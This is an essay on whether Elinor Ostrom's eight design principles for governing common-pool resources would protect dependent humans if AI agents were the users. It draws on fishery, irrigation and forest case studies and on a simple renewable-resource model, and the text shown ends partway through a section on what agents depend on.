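# Ostrom's Principles for Governing Commons When the Users Are AI Agents and the Affected Humans Have No Say

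## Commons, Ostrom's eight principles and the question AI raises

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and what one user takes is no longer there for others. Fishing grounds, forests, pastures and irrigation canals are the usual examples. Many economists and policy analysts expected people who share such a resource to ruin it unless a government or a private owner took charge. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied communities that had avoided ruin without either. In 1990 she listed eight features that the long-lasting communities shared, which researchers call the design principles.

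The users in Ostrom's cases were people, such as fishers, herders and farmers. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems, can be users too. It is far from obvious that the eight features would still work if agents did the harvesting while the humans who depended on the resource had no part in making its rules. Part of the difficulty is defining "work", which first requires some of Ostrom's vocabulary.

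### Stock, flow and open access

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, distinguished a resource system, which is a stock such as the fish in a lake, from the units it yields, which are a flow such as the yearly catch. Many boats can share the lake, but no two can land the same fish. The stock lasts as long as the boats don't, on average, catch fish faster than the fish replace themselves.

Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and the stock grows by a tenth each year. The lake can sustain a yearly catch of 100 tonnes indefinitely. A yearly catch of 150 tonnes shrinks the stock, the smaller stock breeds less, and the lake is empty in the twelfth year. Yet after three years of this overfishing, more than four-fifths of the fish are still there and the catch has not fallen. Real fish do not breed at a fixed rate, but a real stock can also shrink for years before the catch falls.

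A common-pool resource can be man-made. Ostrom's examples include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, where the unit is processing time, and her essay *Reformulating the Commons* adds information bits and budget allocations. Each person's use must leave less for everyone else, so processing time on a busy shared computer is a common-pool resource, while a weather forecast is a public good. Whoever withdraws processing time is a user (Ostrom's word is "appropriator"), whether that is a student or a piece of software.

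A common-pool resource can belong to a government, a private owner, a community or no one, as Ostrom (2009) points out in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. A resource is open access when anyone may use it and no one governs it. A commons is a common-pool resource together with the rules by which a group governs it. Several governments mistook commons for open access and nationalised village forests on the theory that villagers could not manage them, although villages had restricted cutting there for generations. The new agencies could not hire enough foresters, and the badly paid ones they did hire often took bribes. The forests became open access, with bad effects that researchers have documented in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India.

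### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

The theory behind such policies owes much to Garrett Hardin's 1968 article in *Science* on the "tragedy of the commons". Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* gives a numerical example in which two herders share a meadow. If each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both earn nothing. If only one does so, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Overgrazing earns a herder one unit more whatever the other does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so both overgraze and earn nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hardin and others concluded that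 an outside force had to either command the herders or divide the meadow into private plots.

Ostrom accepted the arithmetic but disputed the premise that the herders cannot change it. Prisoners cannot change the terms a district attorney offers them, but people who share a meadow can often talk, agree on limits and pay someone to enforce them. She also showed that the outside remedy depends on accurate information. Suppose an inspector fines overgrazers 2 units. With perfect information the fine works, because next to a restrained neighbour, restraint now brings 10 and overgrazing 9. If the inspector is right only 70% of the time, fining some innocent herders and missing some guilty ones, restraint brings 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders then overgraze again and average −1.4 each, which is worse than having no inspector. In this example the inspector has to be right more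 than 75% of the time. People who use the meadow every day may well know more than a distant official does, though Ostrom did not promise that they would succeed. She wanted to know why some groups escape the trap and others do not.

### The fishing lottery at Alanya

Ostrom's first field example is the inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, which Fikret Berkes had described a few years earlier. About 100 fishers worked there, many of them in boats of two or three people. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the race to reach them was raising everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative, to which half the fishers belonged, spent more than a decade working out by trial and error how to share the sites.

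Their rules require that every licensed fisher be listed each September, whether or not they belong to the cooperative. The fishers also list and name every usable site, spaced so that nets at one do not block the fish from reaching the next. They draw lots for starting places. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May it moves one site west. The fish migrate through the area in one direction during the first period and back during the second, so the rotation gives every boat an equal chance at them.

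A fisher who has a poor site today might consider moving to a good one. But the crew entitled to the good site will be there at dawn, because nobody wastes a good day. The cheater would therefore meet the people he was harming, who have good reason to object. The other fishers will back that crew, since each of them will want the same support when their own good day comes. No one has to hire an inspector, and the few violations that did occur ended in a conversation at the local coffeehouse.

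Outside officials could hardly have designed this scheme, since they would have needed years on the water just to map the sites. The rules settle where each boat may fish but do not limit its catch. They benefited the fishers by ending the fights and the wasted effort. The account offers little evidence about whether they also protected the stock, apart from the observation that the fishers showed no sign of overinvesting in boats and gear.

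### The eight principles

Ostrom first hoped to find the specific rules that went with success. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and recorded the details of 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. They found too many rules, including 27 about who may use a resource and 112 about who may take what, and which ones worked varied from place to place. So Ostrom looked instead for broader regularities that were present in long-surviving systems and missing from failed ones. She called these principles, though she later thought "best practices" might have been a less confusing name. Alanya's scheme was too young to count as a long survivor, but it illustrates most of the principles.

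1. Clear boundaries. It is clear who has the right to take units from the resource and where the resource begins and ends. Alanya has its September list of fishers and its list of named sites.
2. Rules that fit. The rules on taking suit local conditions, and what users get is in proportion to what they put in as labour, materials or money. Alanya's boats change direction in January because the fish do.
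3. Collective choice. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. A recognised right of this kind is a seat. The fishers of Alanya wrote and rewrote their own rules.
4. Monitoring. Someone watches both the resource and the users, and those who watch are users themselves or answer to them. At Alanya this is the crew whose turn it is.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations. Alanya is a poor illustration, since Ostrom reports no scale of penalties there. In three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra such a scale existed on paper, and only the community that strictly applied it managed its forest well.
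6. Conflict resolution. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home, as in the coffeehouse.
7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and the mayor and the local gendarme accept a copy of the signed list each year.
8. Nested layers. Where a resource is part of something larger, small groups handle local matters inside bigger organisations that handle the rest. Many traditional irrigation systems have a group for each branch canal and another for the main one.

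The difficulty with AI already appears in the third principle, where "people whom the rules affect" could mean only those who harvest or everyone who needs the harvest.

### How well the principles have held up

The best-known test of Ostrom's principles is by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies published since Ostrom's book and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The unsupportive studies were mostly theoretical. Nine abstract papers averaged 2.33, while each type of empirical study averaged between 3.50 and 4.04.

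In a second, more informative part of the review, Cox and colleagues drew 77 cases of communities managing a resource from the detailed studies. They noted which principles were present in each case and marked it as a success or a failure wherever the original study was clear about the outcome. They also split three of the eight principles in two, because each joined two separate claims, which made eleven.

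| Principle | Present among successes | Present among failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Those affected can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
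| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Authorities respect the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes, and the link was statistically significant at the 5% level for all except nesting, which was significant at 10%. Recognition by the authorities and nested layers were also present in most of the failures, so they do little to distinguish the two groups. The groups differed most in proportional benefits and accountable monitors. Having monitors who answer to the users separates success from failure better than merely having monitors. The review describes two forests in Nepal. In one, households hired, paid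 and supervised two guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no oversight of them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

These numbers have several limitations. Many case studies never mention some of the principles, so each row rests on a different set of between 22 and 63 cases. The coders also relied on each author's account of both the principles and the outcome, and an author who thinks a community did well may be more likely to describe its rules as fitting. The direction of causation is not always clear either. A study of 95 community forests in India found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response. Cox and colleagues conclude that the principles are well supported but incomplete, that they raise the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and that their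 data cannot show whether the principles apply to anything larger than a community.

Later research has examined which principles depend on each other. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, covering irrigation, fisheries and forests. Successful communities had on average 8.7 of the eleven principles and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of present and absent conditions that go with an outcome. No single principle was enough for success. The two halves of the second principle, local fit and proportional benefits, mattered for all three kinds of resource, and graduated sanctions were next in importance. The importance of other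 principles depended on the setting. Clear boundaries around the users mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, while accountable monitors mattered more in forests and irrigation systems.

The broad finding that the principles work in clusters seems solid, but the exact combinations are much less certain. Only 27 of the cases had complete information, and eleven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 2,048 combinations. Baggio and colleagues warn against general prescriptions, and their coding sometimes differed from that of the earlier review.

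### Success for whom

All of this evidence links the principles to success, which has mostly meant the survival of the resource and sometimes also the welfare of its users. Ostrom called an institution successful if it lets individuals achieve productive outcomes where the temptation to free-ride is always present, and she said she was analysing matters from the appropriators' perspective. The Ostrom Workshop, the Indiana University research centre that continues her work, says in its *Ostrom Design Principles* that a robust institution makes the resource more likely to last and endures across generations because participants keep to its rules. Cox and colleagues counted a case as a success if it reported successful long-term environmental management. Baggio and colleagues used a stricter test, which required no ecological deterioration and no problems of conflict or trust. Neither of these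 two tests measures how people outside the user group fared.

The wider literature is not much better on this point. Barnett, Partelow and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, reviewed 45 studies that each pooled many cases. Twenty-one defined success along a single dimension, which in 14 was the condition or productivity of the resource. Only 19 of the 45 mentioned the groups to whom success was supposed to apply, and three considered equity. The review found seven dimensions of success, including "socio-economic benefits", which is broad enough to cover social welfare, but non-users do not appear as a separate group.

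Whether a commons counts as a success can depend on which outcome is measured. Two of the pooled studies counted an oyster cooperative in Connemara, in the west of Ireland, as a failure because it never rebuilt the native oyster stock as it had said it would. But its members also wanted to keep fish farms off their fishing grounds, and they succeeded. In the reverse case, at Mawlyngbna in India, the forest and the community's institutions were robust, but the community was unequal.

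The gap was a limited problem for Ostrom's purposes because she chose cases in which the users relied heavily on the resource, and excluded those in which users could do major harm to outsiders. The fishers of Alanya would lose their livelihoods if the fishery failed, which is a large part of why we can assume they want good rules.

This no longer follows when the users are AI agents. Suppose agents hold all the fishing rights to the lake with 1,000 tonnes of fish. They agree on a yearly catch of 100 tonnes, divide it in proportion to effort, watch one another, punish cheats mildly at first and settle their disputes within the hour. The government leaves them alone. They sell the whole catch in a distant city, and the money goes to their operators, the people or organisations that run the agents and for whom they act. The lake is a success by the test that Cox and colleagues applied, even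 though the villagers around it, who used to live on the fish, now get none and have no say in the agents' decisions. These villagers are dependents, people whose life or livelihood needs the resource whether or not they use it themselves.

Three outcomes need to be kept separate: whether the resource lasts, whether its users prosper, and whether its dependents get what they need. Any of these can occur without the others. Users can grow rich by emptying one lake and moving on to the next, and the villagers could eat well for eleven years from a catch of 150 tonnes and go hungry in the twelfth. Studies of human commons give good grounds for linking the eight principles to the first outcome and some for linking them to the second, but very little evidence about the third. The third matters most to people who have no say in how the resource is governed, and some researchers fear that humans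 could gradually slide into that position as AI systems take over more of the economy. The remaining questions are which of the principles would still work with agents as the users, and what, if anything, would make those agents leave enough for the villagers.

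## Who counts as a user and who is left outside

The opening chapter of Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), *Reflections on the commons*, limits the study to scarce, renewable resources within a single country, on which between 50 and 15,000 people relied heavily for their income. The users in her cases could seriously harm one another, but she left out any situation in which they could do "major external harm for others". This excluded a factory that pollutes the water of people downstream and any group of users large enough to control the market price of what they took. The second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, restates the condition on external harm by specifying that users' actions have no significant effect on the surroundings of people who live outside the resource.

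Ostrom chose such cases because self-government is easier to observe in them, much as a biologist picks a simple organism to study a process. People who earn much of their living from a resource try hard to solve its problems, perhaps harder than most groups would. If they fail, it is not because the benefits were too small to matter to them. These cases are a narrow category but involve many people. By one estimate Ostrom cites, small inshore fisheries of this kind accounted for 90% of the world's fishers.

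If AI agents fish a lake that villagers depend on and sell the whole catch elsewhere, they harm people outside the group of users. Ostrom set aside this kind of harm, so her analysis does not cover this case.

Ostrom's exclusion of market power also matters here. Many crews in the fisheries she studied sold their catch as soon as they reached port, so plenty of people ate the fish without ever fishing. She could leave these buyers out of her analysis because no group of fishers controlled the price, and a buyer who got nothing from one port could presumably buy from another. The villagers can't buy elsewhere if the lake is their only affordable source of food.

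Studies of human commons are therefore evidence about AI users only by extension, and extending such findings has gone wrong before. In *The Drama of the Commons*, a review that Ostrom co-wrote, Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) compared research on village resources with research on international ones. The village studies suggested that having many users need not prevent cooperation, while the international studies suggested that it makes cooperation less likely. Differences among users seemed to be an obstacle that villagers could often overcome, but they seemed to help countries cooperate. They add that researchers had studied pollution in these terms much less than harvesting, although pollution is where harm to outsiders is most obvious.

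### Drawing the boundary

Ostrom's first principle is to define clearly who has a right to take from the resource, so that others can be kept out. She argued that users have little reason to keep limiting what they take, or to spend a week repairing a canal, if outsiders can take the benefit. She thought some group had to be able to exclude everyone else, but that this was not sufficient, because even a small group of insiders can empty a lake.

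Ostrom's principle requires a clear line between users and outsiders, but the line can exclude people who need the resource, and in her oldest cases it often did. In 1483 the residents of Törbel, a Swiss mountain village, signed articles to regulate their pasture, forests and waste land. A foreigner who bought land in the village gained no right to graze animals on the common pasture or fell timber, and the existing inhabitants decided whom to admit. In Japan, some villages gave almost every household political rights and the use of the common land, while others limited these rights to a smaller group.

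The *zanjeras*, irrigation groups in the northern Philippines, are a more mixed case. Landless tenants could together build a dam and canals and receive in return the right to farm part of the newly watered land. But the founders fixed the number of shares at the start, many people in the area still had no land, and some groups now screen anyone who wants to buy a share or work a plot.

Software also raises the question of what to count as a user. An operator can run one agent or ten thousand copies of it. If every agent gets an equal share of the lake, the operator with the most copies gets the most fish. Japanese villages faced a similar problem with large families. They gave access to households rather than individuals, kept a register of households, and did not let a household split without permission, so a family gained nothing by having more members. The equivalent for AI would be to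 count operators rather than agents and to stop an operator from registering under several names. This rule would make clear who counts as a user, but it would still leave out the villagers.

### Two meanings of "affected"

The third principle looks more promising for the villagers: "Most individuals affected by the operational rules can participate in modifying the operational rules." Operational rules are the day-to-day ones, such as who may fish where and when. "Affected" could mean only the people the rules bind, which in a fishery means the fishers, or everyone who bears the consequences, including a family that only eats the fish. In a fishing village, the two readings cover much the same households. At the agents' lake, the narrower reading lets every agent take part in changing the rules but excludes the villagers.

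Ostrom almost certainly intended the narrow reading. Two sentences later she restates the principle as "appropriator participation in collective choice", using her word for users. Her reason for the principle is that rules come to fit local conditions when "the individuals who directly interact with one another and with the physical world" can change them. This argument is about knowledge, since people who are on the water every day soon notice that a rule isn't working. It gives no particular reason to consult someone who merely needs the catch. Her cases also fit the narrow reading. On the Swiss pastures the users make all the major decisions, and in a *zanjera* each membership share carries one vote.

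Summaries can easily lose this context. Agarwal (2001), in *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour*, gives the condition as ensuring that "those affected by the rules participate in framing and modifying the rules". The paraphrase drops the word "most" and Ostrom's explanation of whom she had in mind. A reader who saw only this version could reasonably think the principle gave every dependent a say. The ambiguity also limits what we can learn about the third principle from the review by Cox and colleagues, since a case could presumably qualify because its users had a say, whether or not anyone else did.

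### Voting at Alicante

Some durable commons fall short even of the narrow reading. Farmers around Alicante, in eastern Spain, have shared irrigation water for centuries and built a large dam in 1594. Ostrom takes her figures from Maass and Anderson, who counted 2,400 farms on 3,700 hectares, 63% of them smaller than one hectare. A farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, which approves the budget and taxes, 1.2 hectares to vote for the twelve-member executive commission, and 3.6 hectares to serve on it.

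At least 63% of the farms were too small to earn their owners a vote of any kind. Even the average farm, at about 1.5 hectares, was too small for a vote in the assembly. Some people may have owned several farms, which would change the proportions, but it still seems unlikely that most farmers had a vote.

The farmers without a vote were still users. Farmers at Alicante could buy and sell water rights as paper scrip, in amounts from an hour of flow down to a third of a minute. The irrigation community charged its expenses to everyone who held these rights, whether or not they could vote. Ostrom writes that her principles characterise all of her long-lasting cases, including this one, but her own figures seem to contradict that claim. One could defend her by counting hectares instead of people, since farms of a hectare or more made up most of the land, but the principle is worded in terms of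 individuals.

The system worked despite its narrow franchise. Maass and Anderson compared several Spanish irrigation systems and found that Alicante's let farmers use their other inputs most efficiently, leaving aside the cost of water and administration. Small farmers could buy water at the same Sunday market as everyone else, although the price could rise very high in a dry spell. Farmers without a vote were probably fairly safe as long as voting farmers wanted the same thing from the canals. People outside a commons are in more danger when their needs differ from those of the people who make its rules.

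### Women outside the forest groups

The needs differed in the village forests that Bina Agarwal, an economist in Delhi, visited in 1998 and 1999. She went to 87 sites where community groups managed the forest, in five Indian states and two districts of Nepal. She mostly used unstructured interviews, sometimes with women and men separately, so her study is better at showing how exclusion works than at measuring how common each effect is.

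Women in these villages gathered most of the firewood and fodder. Under older customs, every resident could typically use the forest. The new groups, many of them started under a 1990 Indian government programme, tied use to membership or some other formal rule. This made the boundary clearer, as the first principle recommends, and excluded many women. Of the 22 Indian states whose rules Agarwal could compare, eight allowed one member per household, which in practice meant the male head. Women were usually less than a tenth of the members in the programme's groups. The few who belonged seldom attended meetings, and when they spoke up, the men gave their opinions little weight.

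The groups then closed the forests so that the trees could recover. Firewood was available at 80 of the 87 sites, and at 45 of them the group had banned collecting it. Twenty-one of the 45 never opened the forest, and the other 24 opened it for a few days a year. An earlier study by Sarin had found that at some sites in Gujarat and West Bengal, a woman who used to gather a load of wood in one or two hours now needed four or five. Women instead burned dung, crop waste and leaves, which need constant tending, or went without a fire in the Nepalese winter. Some all-male youth clubs in Orissa sold wood from forests they had closed to everyone else and spent the money on a religious festival or a clubhouse. In Pingot, a village in Gujarat that had won an award for conservation, a woman said of the men and the forest that "they don't even allow us to look at it".

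By the usual measure, many of these groups succeeded. Young trees often grew back on badly degraded land in the drier parts of India within five to seven years. Yet women in many regions reported shortages even after eight or ten years of protection, although many places had enough wood. Agarwal cites an estimate that some villages in Gujarat had many times the forest they needed to supply their own fuel. Even if that was an exaggeration, she thought, the groups could probably have let people take more without harming the forest. These forests show why equity has to be a criterion separate from sustainability and efficiency, as it is in Dietz and colleagues' list.

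Users who want something else from a resource, or who need little from it, can protect it too strictly for the people who live on it. This danger is different from overuse, and someone inspecting only the condition of the resource would miss it.

Shutting women out also made the forests harder to protect. In one village that Arun Agrawal studied, women made up 70–80% of the reported offenders between 1951 and 1991, and many of them came from poor and low-caste households. Men on patrol were wary of confronting women who came for wood, because the women could accuse them of harassment. At Machipada, in Gujarat, a women's patrol showed Agarwal illegal cuttings that the men had not noticed. Sharma and Sinha studied twelve forest councils in the hills of Uttar Pradesh, and the four they judged robust all had active women's associations. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the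 other evidence.

Better evidence on what happens when women are included comes from *Gender and Green Governance* (Agarwal, 2010), which statistically analyses a survey of community forestry groups in India and Nepal in the early 2000s. Where more women took part, they had more influence over decisions, the group made and enforced its rules on forest use differently, and the forest was in better condition. It is still hard to be sure of cause and effect, because groups with many women are unusual in other ways. On earlier visits, Agarwal had found them mostly where a charity, an official or a foreign donor had pushed for them, or where many of the men had left to find work. Such outside help might itself improve a forest. However, Nepal's all-women groups typically received small plots of largely barren land, so they are unlikely to have started with an advantage.

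The result gives some support to the broad reading of "affected", because Ostrom's own case for the third principle was about knowledge, and the women knew things about the forest that the rule-makers did not. How far this argument applies when the users are AI agents depends on what the humans know. Villagers who have fished a lake for decades could tell newly arrived agents a good deal about it. Once the agents have sensors in the water and ten years of catch records, the villagers may have little to add about the fish, though they would still know better than anyone whether they had enough to eat.

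### What people outside can still do

The women still found ways to get into the forest. At Tallo Goungonda, in Nepal, poor women told Agarwal that they went for wood at night, feeling their way with a stick. In one village in Gujarat, the committee agreed to open the forest for a few days a year only after women quarrelled with the forest guard so persistently that the guard threatened to resign. These tactics depend on a forest that is easy to enter and a guard who gets tired of arguing. Villagers could still slip out onto the agents' lake at night, but they could not do the same with a resource behind an access system, such as processing time on a shared computer, and arguing would not wear down a program that did the guard's job.

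Withholding labour works only if the other side needs it. Many women patrolled the forests without any formal role. In several places they stopped after the men's committee failed to punish offenders the women had caught, and the forest lost some of its most careful guards. In Gujarat some women refused to join their group unless they got a share of their own. AI agents also need things from people, including electricity, hardware and customers. But the people who supply these may not be the ones who depend on the lake, and villagers have no such leverage if they have nothing the agents want.

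The women's closest tie to the rule-makers was often marriage. A firewood shortage could affect the whole household, and a woman could complain at home about a rule she had no chance to oppose at a meeting. But the tie was weakened because some families saved fuel by heating bathwater only for the husband, and many men did not tell their wives what a meeting had decided. Agents lack even this tie because they have no relatives. Their operators do, and an operator who lives beside the lake may hear about the fish from a sister or a neighbour, though one on another continent probably won't.

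These methods gained the women little, usually just a short opening of the forest. Agarwal concludes that complaining about rules or breaking them is seldom the most effective way to change them. Ostrom had already noted in *Reflections on the commons* that powerful people who gain from the existing rules may block any change, and that a group in this position may need outside help.

Pressure from charities and sympathetic officials led a number of Indian states to open membership to women. One charity in Gujarat insisted that women make up half of any new group it started. Another took women's complaints about firewood to a group's meeting, and the group opened a forest that it had closed completely. Women have also led their own movements for forest rights. *Deconstructing identity politics in forest governance through women-led conservation movements* reviews such movements in South Asia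 since independence, but also finds that gender norms, caste and customary land tenure limit women's participation across the region.

Of all these means, an appeal to outside authority is the most likely to still work when the users are AI agents. The people around the lake, unlike the agents, vote and hold office, and a government can order an operator to switch its agents off. The women had no comparable remedy against the men, so in this respect people who face AI users are in a stronger position, but only as long as the government listens to them more than to the operators.

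A change in the law may also take a long time to reach the people who use the forest. Agarwal found that the village was harder to win over than the state. Four years after West Bengal changed its rules to admit women, a study of 19 groups found that barely two-fifths of the members knew about the change. Agents would presumably learn of a new rule the same day, but they might not listen to the new members any more than the men did.

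## Why users hold back: dependence, time horizon and the option to leave

The villagers would need less help from a government if the agents voluntarily left enough fish in the lake. Human users often hold back, and Ostrom thought this had a lot to do with how long they expected to stay.

### Village boats and trawlers

People usually value a benefit they will get in ten years less than the same benefit today, and the discount rate measures how much less. At a rate of 4% a year, 104 fish next year are worth as much as 100 fish now. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom compares fishers who live beside an inshore fishery with the operators of large trawlers that can work anywhere along the coast. The local fishers hope their grandchildren will make a living from the same water, so they discount its future yield only slightly. The trawler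 operators can go elsewhere once the local fish are gone, so fish left in the water are worth much less to them.

Discount rates also depend on security. A family that may not have enough food this year will discount next year's catch heavily, however attached it is to the place. Fishers who have limited their catch for years will do the same if they see that outsiders can destroy the stock anyway. In this account, patience comes largely from circumstances, although Ostrom thought a community's norms affected it too. Her later paper *Reformulating the Commons* gives two reasons why a user's discount rate might be low. The user may expect to have grandchildren in the same place, or may hold a secure property right in the resource. AI agents have no grandchildren, but they or their operators could hold such a right.

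The essay lists dependence as a separate condition. Users who want new rules have to agree on them, change how they fish and pay for monitoring for years. They will do this only if they expect to gain more than they give up, and someone who earns little from a lake has little to gain. Users with good alternatives may prefer to "mine" a resource and move on, assuming they will always find another.

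Something like this happened to sea urchins, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan. After Japan's own stock collapsed in the mid-1970s, its buyers turned to increasingly distant coasts, reaching Maine in 1987. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that Maine's catch rose from 1.4 million pounds that year to about 42 million in 1993. By 2009 it had fallen to 1.45 million. Harvesting began near Portland, where the first buyers were, and spread east along the coast as the western stocks ran down.

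Berkes, Hughes and colleagues warn in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006) that this kind of exploitation can deplete stocks faster than regulators respond. They use "roving bandits", a phrase from the economist Mancur Olson, for distant markets as well as distant boats. In Maine's urchin fishery, it was mainly the market that moved on. Robert Steneck, a co-author, says in the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries* that almost all of the state's 1,500 urchin harvesters went out of business. With that much to lose, they might have been expected to protect the stock.

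### Rules that fit, and shares in proportion

Part of the explanation lies in Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit local conditions and benefits should match contributions.

Johnson and colleagues think Maine's urchin rules failed because they did not fit local conditions. Urchins gather on rocky ledges, and whether a ledge recovers depends on conditions within an area tens of metres to a couple of hundred metres across. The state divided its whole coast into only two zones. It stopped issuing new licences in 1994 and set seasons and size limits, but no catch limits. A diver who left a ledge alone to let its urchins fatten could not keep other divers off it. Each ledge therefore remained open access, even though the fishery was closed to newcomers. The study rests on long interviews with only four fishers, a buyer and two government scientists, so this explanation is less certain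 than the collapse itself. It is, however, consistent with the record of Maine's lobster fishery, which has done much better under rules that operate at several scales and roughly match the groups in which lobstermen fish.

Proportional benefits give each user a reason to accept the rules. Many irrigation systems allocate water according to how much land a farmer owns and use the same formula to divide the maintenance work. Ostrom stressed that participants themselves have to consider the arrangement fair.

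For people with no say in the rules, however, proportionality may make matters worse. The villagers put no labour or money into the agents' fishery, so a rule that divides the catch by contribution gives them nothing. They could argue that they contribute by staying off the lake, or that there are fish to catch only because their grandparents limited their own fishing. But the participants judge what is fair, and the villagers are not participants. Fitting rules to "local conditions" poses a similar problem. Ostrom's examples include soil, slope and crops, and a village's need for food would count only if the rule-makers chose to count it.

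### How many fish a patient group would leave

Economists have a standard model of how much of a renewable resource it pays to keep. Hatcher, in *Renewable resource exploitation*, and Diekert (2013), in *Optimal management of renewable resources*, both set it out for a fishery. Let S be the stock of fish, K the largest stock the lake can support, and r the yearly rate at which a very small stock would grow. The amount the stock grows in a year, F(S), is then

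F(S) = rS(1 − S/K)

The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed or when the lake is so crowded that the fish run short of food or space. It grows fastest at half of K.

Suppose the users cooperate so well that they act like a single owner, that catching fish costs them nothing and that the price never changes. Let δ be their discount rate, and let F′(S) be the amount by which yearly growth changes when the lake holds one more fish. The users can catch that fish now, sell it and earn a return of δ on the money. Or they can leave it and have F′(S) more fish to catch every year. Leaving it is better as long as F′(S) is greater than δ, so they keep the stock at the point where the two are equal:

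F′(S) = r(1 − 2S/K) = δ, which gives S* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

S* is the stock users choose to keep, and F(S*) is what they can then take each year. If δ is at least r, they keep nothing. The equation also shows why being able to leave has the same effect as impatience. If users can sell the fish and earn 20% a year on another lake, they will leave fish in this one only if doing so returns at least 20% a year, however patient they are.

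As an illustration, take a lake with K = 100 and r = 0.4.

| Users' discount rate | Stock they keep | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10 |
| 4% | 45 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 25 | 7.5 |
| 40% or more | 0 | 0, once the last fish is sold |

Now suppose that the villagers drink from the lake and need a fish stock of 60, because the fish eat algae that would otherwise foul the water. Users with a discount rate of 4% keep only 45. The fish last indefinitely and the users prosper, but the water is undrinkable. A stock of 60 would still yield 9.6 a year, 3% less than the users take now. To reach it, they would have to forgo 15 units of catch once, which means about a year and a half without fishing. At 4%, this loss and the slightly smaller catch afterwards would together reduce the lake's value to them by about 9%.

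Greater patience would not solve the villagers' problem. In this example, users who care only about their catch would keep 50 fish rather than 60, even if they valued the distant future as much as the present, because every fish beyond 50 slows the growth of the stock.

### What the example leaves out

Much of this result depends on the assumption that fishing is free. Fish are usually harder to catch when they are scarce, which gives users a reason to keep more of them. Suppose the cost of catching a fish rises in inverse proportion to the stock, so that fishing stops paying once the stock is down to 30. The same users, still at 4%, would then keep about 62, and the villagers would have clean water even though the users had not considered them. But if better machines made it profitable to fish down to a stock of 10, the users would keep only about 51, and the villagers would lose their clean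 water even though no one had become less patient. This is a worry with AI agents, since cheaper harvesting is one of the main reasons to use them.

Harvesting costs also affect whether wiping out a species can ever be optimal. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, showed that even a very slow-growing species should survive under a more usual assumption about harvest technology than the special ones behind a widely cited article, which had argued that extinction could be socially optimal if a species grows slowly enough. However, some stocks die out once they fall below a minimum size, which the formula above ignores. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that a sole owner of such a stock may do best by harvesting it to extinction at any discount rate, if the stock is small enough to begin with.

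The example also leaves out bad years, changing prices and species that eat one another. In *Capital Theory and the Economics of Fisheries*, Clark and Munro (2017) discuss some limitations of their earlier work on fisheries as capital, but argue that this kind of analysis now matters for policy.

Perfect cooperation may be the least realistic assumption. In an open-access fishery, a boat that leaves a fish in the water mostly leaves it for another boat. Hatcher points out that firms in this position behave as if their discount rate were infinite, so even patient users could empty a lake. *Golden Rule in Cooperative Commons* (Flåm, 2023) offers a more hopeful model, in which a planner sets the total quota, users trade shares of it, and the commons can settle at an efficient, steady stock. Experiments with simulated fisheries give some idea of whether AI agents can cooperate this well. But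 even if they can, the example suggests they would still not keep enough for the villagers.

### What an agent depends on

AI agents need computing power, and the computers need electricity and cooling. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats these as hard limits on what agents can do, and calculates from an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity demand will grow 2.28-fold between 2024 and 2030. Agents also need data and access to the systems they work through. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that today's agents typically rely on a human operator for computing power and tools. An agent's running costs include calls to the AI model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and it can support itself financially once its expected revenue covers them all.

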